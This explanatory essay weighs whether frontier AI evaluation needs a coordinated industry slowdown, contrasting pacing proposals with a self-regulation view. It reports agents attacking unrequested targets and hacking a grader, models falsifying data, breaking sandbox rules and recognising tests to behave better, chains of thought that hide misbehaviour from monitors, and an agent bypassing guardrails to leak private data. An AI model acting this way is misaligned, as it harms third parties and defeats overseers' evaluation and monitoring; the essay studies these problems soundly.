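# Does the safety evaluation of frontier AI models require a collective slowdown?

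## Evaluation, release and pacing: what the dispute is about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before a company releases a new model to the public, it runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether the model is dangerous. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies argued that capabilities were rising too fast for this safety work to keep up, and that developers should slow down together. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, answered that each developer can test its own models and hold back the unsafe ones without asking anything of its rivals. His answer amounts to a separation view, which treats the evaluation of a model as independent of the pace of the industry.

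The two sides partly talk past each other, because "evaluation" and "slowing down" each cover several different things.

### From training to release

A developer starts with pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* that this stage can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model, for instance by training it further on people's ratings of its answers. After that, the developer runs many internal tests and brings in outside auditors, often safety groups in the United States and Britain.

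Release means making the model available to people outside the company. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff use the model for their work, which includes building the next model. It happens before release, and sometimes without it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI models building more capable AI models, which then do the same, and much of the alarm of 2026 concerns its early stages. Some models are never released. OpenAI described one of the two models involved in the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face as a research prototype that it had never meant to release, in a disclosure that Nolan quotes.

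A developer can evaluate a model during training, before its own staff start to rely on it, and again before outsiders get it. Anthropic had long asked for mandatory risk assessments of models on commercial release. By November 2026, Amodei wanted them each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Anthropic had by then acted on a similar idea, delaying the full internal deployment of one advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

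### What the tests measure

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, including dangerous things, when testers push it as far as they can. One such evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent (a model that acts by itself with software tools) can exploit real software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model after reducing their tendency to refuse such work, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Reducing refusals is appropriate for this kind of test because a refusal would hide the ability that the testers want to measure.

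Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do and whether that matches what its developer intends. For example, testers give an agent a task and permission to use only certain systems, then watch whether it uses any others. An agent that does so fails the evaluation even if it does the task well. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra and spoke of the need to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

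Safeguard tests check the protections around a model. A tester might play a criminal who disguises requests for attack code as homework, and count how many the developer's misuse filter catches. Anthropic postponed the launch of some models in autumn 2026 while it improved its tools for detecting misuse.

A good result on one of these tests cannot stand in for another. An excellent misuse filter, for example, is little help against a model that escapes its test environment on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that misuse depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, whereas loss of control depends on how carefully a company trains the model, how well it can examine the model's internal workings, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

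### Four things people call slowing down

The mildest option is to delay one release. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reported that Meta held back its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security", in Zuckerberg's words, and did not ask other developers to wait. Such a delay keeps the model from the public, but the developer may still use it internally or train the next one.

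A company can also delay its own training. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and promised to extend the delay if safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. Smaller research projects continued. Delaying one training run by six weeks delays overall AI progress by much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks his model somewhat understates the delay, and he favours a much longer stop, so the figure is best treated as rough. Postponing training and postponing release are both forms of unilateral delay,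 in which one developer waits whatever its rivals do.

Collective pacing is a deliberate limit, agreed or imposed, on how fast several developers advance capabilities. Training continues under this limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used pacing to mean that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators should confirm this. He explicitly did not mean a halt to training or technical progress.

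A pause, the strictest form of pacing, stops some class of development for a time. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations over an international slowdown would follow. Amodei rejects pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable".

In everyday usage, "pause" can also mean a unilateral delay. UA.News called Anthropic's training delay a "six-week pause", and OpenAI wrote that it had "paused" training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, but each company was acting unilaterally. The distinction matters because a defender of the separation view can welcome every unilateral delay on record without supporting a collective slowdown. Zuckerberg offered Meta's own delay as proof that the industry needs no pact.

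### From the 2023 letter to November 2026

An earlier demand for a pause came in March 2023, when the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on the website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so developers would have had little to study in the extra time. He thinks this objection no longer applies, since current models offer plenty to learn from.

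Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an early version of collective pacing. The leading developers might agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability. This was one of several possibilities it mentioned, including a joint project run by major governments.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures within about a day and later 1,386. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated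 AI development".

Several signatories run the work in question. They include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief scientist and chief research officer of OpenAI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, also signed, though the company's chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown seven weeks later.

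The request is narrower than the headlines about it suggest. The signatories do not ask for a pause or for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but would like the option of slowing later. The text does not use the word "evaluation". Its stated purposes for gaining time are to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which may include evaluation but go well beyond it.

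The signatories did not all agree on the remedy either. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The statement is good evidence that many insiders see competitive pressure as a real obstacle, but weak evidence that pacing would work, since the signatories say that the tools do not exist.

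In September the heads of the companies took up the argument in public. On 12 September Amodei went beyond the text he had signed and called for capability improvement to actually slow. He proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised to take in such evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Neither reply endorses the whole plan, and Musk's commits him to no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

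Zuckerberg replied in a post on 15 September that every lab has "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, similarly said that companies should not release products unless they are confident the products are safe, and that market pressure will make them comply.

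Meanwhile, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A few days earlier, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* had cited The Washington Post's observation that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced systems despite their public calls to slow down.

Both companies published new statements on 30 November, Anthropic first and OpenAI a few hours later, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei announced the training delay and outlined legislation that would require outside testing and a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence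 may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before developers cross each new capability threshold. They also complained, on a point central to the dispute, that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies work to comparable standards, and that its own stop in September came "at a real competitive cost".

### What "requires" could mean

"Evaluation requires pacing" can mean at least three things, and the people who argue for pacing do not all mean the same one.

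The strongest version of the claim is that no sound evaluation is possible unless capabilities advance more slowly. On this view the obstacle is scientific, because nobody yet knows how to establish that a very capable model is safe, and models are improving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Lifland comes close to this view. He expects contested judgement calls over whether to block a model, "given the current state of the science of risk assessment", and thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Altman and Brockman report that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. However, a developer that cannot test its model properly could stop alone until it can. The conclusion that everyone must slow down therefore requires the further premise that rivals' untested models would put the public in the same danger.

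More often, advocates of pacing say the obstacle is the market. They argue that sound evaluation is possible but takes time, and that no developer takes enough because it would lose ground to those that did not. *Pacing the Frontier* makes this argument when it says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and OpenAI's November complaint relies on it too. The unilateral delays of 2026 show that a company can tolerate some waiting, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all held something back without a pact. But these delays lasted weeks or months, and OpenAI gave no figure for how much its own delay had set it back, so it remains unclear whether a company could tolerate a delay long enough for a proper evaluation.

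On the weakest reading, pacing improves evaluation but isn't required for it. In September, Amodei listed more time for testing among the benefits of pacing, along with better alignment and better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Zuckerberg could grant this without giving up his position, since Meta too took extra months over Muse. The remaining questions are how much better the tests would become and whether that gain justifies slowing a whole industry.

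Evidence bears differently on each of these claims. If models can often tell a test from real use and behave better during the test, that would support the claim that sound evaluation is out of reach for now, but it would not bear on the claim about competition. A company that waits half a year and keeps its customers is a counterexample to the claim about competition, though keeping them does not show that its tests were sound. If evaluators find more faults in six weeks than in two, that shows extra time helps. It does not show that the two-week test was worthless or that the developer could not have taken the six weeks on its own.

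## The two arguments, premise by premise

Neither Amodei nor Zuckerberg numbered the premises of his September argument, but both arguments can be set out as numbered premises, which makes it easier to see which claims they share.

### Amodei's case

Amodei's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Capabilities are advancing faster than developers' ability to prevent the risks that come with them.
2. Developers would use extra time well enough to reduce those risks substantially.
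3. No company can take that time alone.
4. Coordination, first among companies and later among governments, can supply it.

So developers should slow down together.

In an earlier essay, Amodei had dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would continue regardless. In September he gave two reasons for changing his mind, and both support the claim that capabilities are advancing faster than risk prevention.

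One is speed. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models have become better at helping to build their successors. He fears that this process, left unchecked, could outrun developers' ability to understand and control what they build. As the head of an AI company, he is well placed to observe such an acceleration, but he also has a commercial reason to advertise it. His premise that safety work will fall behind is a forecast, and it holds only if the models speed up capability research more than safety research. In November he himself counted well-directed AI systems among the best defences against carelessly built ones.

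The other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. By Amodei's account, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader, the system that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a swarm just as misaligned but more capable might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presents this as a worry, not a calculation. It assumes that models will become more capable without becoming better aligned, which is the assumption Zuckerberg goes on to attack.

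Amodei also wants all frontier developers to act as if the incident had happened to them, rather than treat it as one company's failure. Similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He would also use the time for what he calls "operational excellence", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. A year or two is much longer than any of the unilateral delays of 2026.

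The premise that no company can take the time alone rests on commercial pressure. Amodei warns of a race to the bottom, and he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. The premise combines two claims. The first is that a company which waits will lose customers, investors and staff to rivals which do not. The second is that even a company rich enough to wait for years could not protect the public from its competitors' models by waiting. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no delay at Anthropic would have stopped them. Evidence that one company survived a delay does not weaken this second claim.

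For the coordination itself, Amodei proposes three steps, which he says developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. Without them, nobody could verify that a company was keeping a promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
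3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other developers. Amodei argued that companies should voluntarily set common standards in the meantime because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express. He would first seek narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow.

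He adds the condition that American companies should not slow down by themselves if Chinese developers remain free to advance. He therefore combines pacing with tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft. He hopes that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate. By that reasoning, the democracies can slow down on their own only while their lead lasts.

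### The separation view

Zuckerberg's argument is shorter:

1. A developer can judge whether its own models are safe.
2. It can withhold a model that is not.
3. Customers and legal liability give it good reason to do so.
4. It therefore needs no agreement with its rivals.

In the full post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, Zuckerberg writes that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive "to move at the pace required to train its models safely". He thus concedes that safety can require a developer to go more slowly, and objects only to making one developer's pace depend on another's.

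He does least to defend the idea that a developer can judge its own models. He says that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, already uses independent evaluators and advisers in several areas because they improve its work, and that he would like a larger and more varied supply of them. Outside evaluators can correct a developer's bias or blind spots, but even a larger supply of them cannot judge a model's safety if nobody yet knows how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

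The claim that a developer can withhold an unsafe model is much easier to defend, as the unilateral delays of 2026 show.

On motives, Zuckerberg expects users to reject agents that do not do what they ask, and he expects liability to deter companies from causing harm. He also writes that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that will most distinguish models, so any lab that neglects them "will fall behind". If he is right, Amodei's account of the race is mistaken, because companies would be racing to improve alignment along with everything else. But the prediction applies most directly to faults that customers notice and mind. It applies less directly to the July swarm, which was working inside an OpenAI evaluation and attacked a company that was not acting as OpenAI's customer.

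Zuckerberg's last proposal is that other labs follow Meta, which he writes has committed the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He evidently shares some of Amodei's unease about AI that builds AI. But the commitment is a loose limit because it fixes a share of compute, not an amount. A company that doubled its total compute could double the compute it used for self-improvement and still meet the commitment. An outsider would also have trouble checking it without the sort of access that Amodei wants evaluators to have.

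Huang made a more general argument at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He called safety an engineering problem, not a legal one, according to ETV Bharat. He argued that humans can control AI systems because humans build them, so there is less need for new regulation or a slowdown. Zuckerberg said he agreed with Huang about safety.

Huang's inference is weaker than his premise. Engineers do build these systems, but they train a model's behaviour into it instead of writing it line by line, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did things their builders had not asked for. Being able to retrain a model after it misbehaves is a form of control, and it is useful if the first misbehaviour does little harm. Calling safety an engineering problem also doesn't settle how fast to go, because engineering takes time. Amodei also believes that careful builders can make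 AI safe, and he lists "operational excellence" among the uses for the extra months. He and Huang disagree about whether the builders have enough time.

*The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published in August, warned of the risks if a select few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. His September post ends on the same theme, with a call to maintain the right balance of power. He does not spell out the connection to pacing, but a pact among the leading developers would give a handful of companies, or the governments supervising them, a say over how fast everybody else may go. Someone who fears concentrated control more than misaligned models could reject such a pact even after accepting all of Amodei's premises about risk.

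### The Muse delay

Zuckerberg gave one example, Meta's own delay of Muse. Muse is an agent, known inside the company as Hatch, that connects to a person's email, calendar, payments and other apps and carries out tasks such as booking travel or selling a car. Several news reports called it a model, and it is easy to confuse with Muse Spark, a family of Meta models.

Meta launched the agent on 8 September, in the United States only. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said that the company had delayed the release in April to make the agent more secure, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, a syndicated story that draws on internal posts seen by Reuters. The delay was about five months counting from April, which fits Zuckerberg's "several months".

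However, the date moved more than once. In June Meta was planning a broader American launch for July, according to internal documents reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month*. By August Meta's documents gave a date of late August or early September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Reportedly Set To Roll Out 'Hatch' AI Agent Platform*. Neither outlet explains why the launch slipped from July. Shah's explanation covers the April decision, and safety work may or may not account for the rest of the delay.

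Shah said the extra work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" of Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance, but he did not say what the thresholds were. Shortly before the launch, The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go* described an extensive effort to make the agent safe, which provides some independent support for the claim that Meta took the work seriously.

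Meta did not slow its model development in the meantime. It released Muse Spark in April, a version for autonomous coding and desktop control in July, and another in August together with a software-engineering agent. It also released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that can run on a personal computer. Asianet Newsable reports that Meta had sped up to close the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Muse delay was a real unilateral delay, but it is weak evidence about whether a developer would hold back its most capable model or stop training the next one, because Meta did neither.

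The agent still had serious faults when it went on sale. That week, employees testing it reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission. In one case, after a prompt asking it to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Other complaints were less serious. An agent that was supposed to watch for scarce tickets stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, kept getting logged out. Some testers were delighted, including one who relied on Muse for travel arrangements throughout a three-week honeymoon.

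More problems emerged after the launch. In November Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about undesired behaviour, for a story The Straits Times ran as *Not a-Muse-d!*. One employee received two bank balances that were not his, though he had never discussed banking with Muse. Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not knowingly connected. Meta's spokesperson called these isolated incidents and said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, which the company had already dealt with. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to real people or Muse had made them up.

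There is stronger evidence for the Signal problem. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to reproduce it. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it did so on an Android phone through its access to notifications, and on an Apple laptop by combining accessibility and screenshot tools. The same request failed on an iPhone. These tests confirm that the agent could reach the messages without going through Meta's tool for connecting apps. Only the employees reported that it would bring them up unprompted.

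These complaints are limited evidence. Many of the posts come from a group Meta set up for staff to report faults, and two dozen complaints are few compared with more than ten million downloads. Shah had said openly that nobody could promise an agent that makes no mistakes. The reported failures concern privacy and reliability, and none comes close to the catastrophe Amodei describes.

The case does bear on whether a developer can judge its own models. Meta set the threshold, decided that Muse had passed it, and put the agent on sale the same week its own staff were reporting that it leaked private data. Either the company's tests had missed those faults, or the company knew of them and thought them tolerable. Better tests would help in the first case. In the second, the problem is which faults a company will accept when it also wants to sell the product. A slower industry would change that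 only if Meta had chosen the launch date out of fear of rivals, and the reports contain no direct evidence that it did. Meta's terms of service also hold users responsible for what the agent does, which fits poorly with Zuckerberg's appeal to liability.

### Where the two sides part

Both men want outside evaluators. Zuckerberg would let each lab decide whom to invite and what to show them, whereas Amodei's embedded evaluators could examine the training process as well as the finished model. Both also think a developer should hold back a model that looks dangerous. Amodei says the risk depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to do this, while Zuckerberg does not mention a requirement in his post.

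Musk took a position between them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not be an adequate safeguard, because models can do damage before release, as the July swarm did during a test.

Both men rely on competition to make AI safer. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices force others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few candidates have mentioned it. He calls these effects very strong, but he also thinks the pressure to cut corners is very real and that the industry currently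 needs to slow down as well as compete on safety. Zuckerberg mentions only the pressure that improves safety. The dispute is therefore partly about the relative strength of these two pressures.

In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for its own models. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law that would bind every developer, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The gap fits his claim that competition limits what a single developer will do. It fits equally well with a company choosing a gesture that required little of it, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the two numbers alone.

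Zuckerberg's conclusion also depends on labs actually taking the precautions he says they can take. He writes that every lab can take its own precautions, and repeatedly that other labs can do what Meta does. Even if they can, the public is safe only when every lab capable of causing widespread harm takes enough precautions. Amodei's futility argument applies here, and Meta's good behaviour over Muse, however genuine, cannot refute it. Zuckerberg could reply that liability and customers will push careless labs to take precautions too, but those incentives would have to work on the worst developer, and before the harm occurs.

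Amodei also has critics among people who are worried about AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei asserts but does not defend his central claim, that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice. But he thinks that Anthropic's idea of "the top" is still woefully inadequate, and that by racing towards superintelligence Anthropic draws other companies into that race as well as the race for better practices. Mowshowitz was not writing about Zuckerberg, but his doubt would apply with more force to the separation view, which relies on the same confidence in careful builders and gives them no extra time.

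Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, questions instead whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he thinks the worst outcomes are likely when a few unconstrained companies compete for market share and investors' money. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down.

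A leading company could gain from a limit that holds everyone in place. Meta, which was trying to catch up, could gain from having no limit, and Nvidia sells more chips when the industry hurries. These interests don't make any of the premises false, but they are a reason to want someone outside the three companies to check the premises. Amodei's plan would at least let outsiders see the evidence, while Zuckerberg would let each company decide how much of it outsiders see.

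## Whether tests before release can show that a model is safe

Zuckerberg's argument depends on developers being able to judge whether their own models are safe. They base that judgement largely on the tests they run before release, and these tests are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's experts had the model try to break into a widely used web browser without any ideas from them. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours on a version that lacked some of the browser's protections, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This success proves that the model can carry out such an attack, but a failure would have proved much less, because Astra might have succeeded with a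 different prompt, better tools or more time. OpenAI therefore treats the results of its capability evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Alignment evaluations have the same asymmetry, and its size can be calculated. If a model misbehaves with probability p each time it meets a certain kind of situation, the chance that it behaves well in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves at most 1% of the time in that kind of situation.

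That limit holds only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Suppose that it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises half of them. Then 150 of the 300 runs would come out clean however badly the model behaves elsewhere. Only the other 150 are informative, so the limit on the failure rate rises to 3/150, or 2%. If the model recognises every relevant test, no number of clean runs can put a limit on the failure rate.

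Overlooking failures weakens the evidence in the same way. If the tester also misses half of the failures in the runs that the model doesn't recognise as tests, 300 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 75, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 4%.

These limits show only which failure rates the tester can rule out, not how often the model fails. The model may never fail, and a model that recognises tests may behave just as well when it isn't being tested.

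### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers usually measure it through the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. They count the runs in which the model writes that it may be in an evaluation.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, first saw a model spontaneously recognise that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk about Apollo's work, describes how quickly the problem grew. In a joint study that year, Apollo and OpenAI used artificial situations to test whether models would covertly pursue their own goals, and tried a training method intended to prevent this. The method greatly reduced covert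 misbehaviour, but it also at least doubled evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3 model. In a larger experimental model, awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, the training in which a model earns rewards for successful work. The later version regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

The study tested whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, covert misbehaviour rose. When they inserted such reasoning into runs that had lacked it, misbehaviour fell. Both effects were statistically clear but partial. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may also have been weighing other things, or that it may have remained partly aware of the test after its visible reasoning was deleted. Because the researchers altered the reasoning themselves,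 the results are much better evidence than a correlation that awareness affects behaviour. However, the situations were artificial, so the results do not show how large the effect would be in ordinary work.

Preventing evaluation awareness during training looks difficult. Apollo and OpenAI filtered out training examples that contained signs of it, but it still increased during a fairly short training run. Hobbhahn therefore expects it in any model trained with reinforcement learning.

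The evaluations of 2026 mostly support his view. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs showed significantly more awareness of being tested than those of earlier models. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of such awareness that Apollo had observed up to May 2026. Zuckerberg's company therefore has at least as much reason as its rivals to distrust a test that finds no problems.

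Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model voiced so much awareness of being tested, according to a passage of Anthropic's system card that Ivanov quotes. Apollo had received one version of the model on 24 January and another two days later. It found no egregious misalignment, but thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

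The percentages have not risen steadily. Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo found awareness in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI later reported 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and wrote that Apollo had not had access to Sol's chain of thought. The model versions, the tests or the amount of reasoning allowed may differ between these reports, so comparisons are reliable only within one set of tests.

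All of these figures also count only the awareness of being tested that a model puts in writing. Hobbhahn points out that when a tester finds awareness in 20% of runs, nobody knows how far to trust the other 80%. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it acknowledged finding that the model did not always put its awareness into words.

### What outside testers concluded about Astra

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told listeners that Astra recognised tests around half the time, and that OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Her figure is roughly right, but her claim about the testers goes further than their published conclusions.

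Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days, and on two of them it could run the model many times and read its chain of thought. It used six environments designed to draw out deception or sabotage. In one, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

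In Apollo's environments, Astra voiced evaluation awareness in 50.6% of samples at its maximum reasoning effort and in 41.1% at the xhigh setting. When OpenAI had Astra redo ordinary coding tasks, it found awareness in 9.6% of them. "Around half" is therefore a fair description of Apollo's results at one setting, but not of the model in general.

Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". This judgement applies only to Apollo's own results, so outsiders may still have learned something. It also concerns alignment, not whether Astra was safe to release behind OpenAI's safeguards.

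The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, learned a good deal from testing Astra. It found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research. It also ran difficult simulated hacking exercises, involving no real systems, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra did things it was not permitted to do. For example, it wrote malicious code as a contribution to an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did such things in 2 of 500 runs.

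Evaluation awareness makes these failures harder to interpret as well. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, those attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But UK AISI notes that, in earlier incidents, other developers' models mistook parts of a real environment for a simulation before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested could do real harm when it mistakes a real environment for a test.

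OpenAI's own tests gave a better result. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding system. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra took a forbidden way around the problem in 12% of runs of UK AISI's test, which also involved an agent struggling with a hard hacking problem. A perfect record on one test therefore guaranteed very little about results on a similar one. OpenAI accepts this, and six days after release it expanded its warning that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

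Neither Apollo nor UK AISI vouched for Astra's overall alignment. OpenAI released Astra based on its own evidence and safeguards, knowing that Apollo put little weight on its clean results.

### Chains of thought that reveal less

A tester who distrusts a model's behaviour can still read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor, which puts this second check in doubt.

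Much of the loss occurs because Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought than Sol, some of them almost empty, and leaves out details that would reveal misbehaviour. When Astra reasons at length, most of the difference disappears.

Astra can also solve problems without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates 15 to 40 minutes for Astra on a broader set of tasks, though Astra came close to exhausting the set. The same team had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

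OpenAI tested whether models can control what their reasoning shows by giving them ordinary problems along with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or think about something else. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered a history question correctly.

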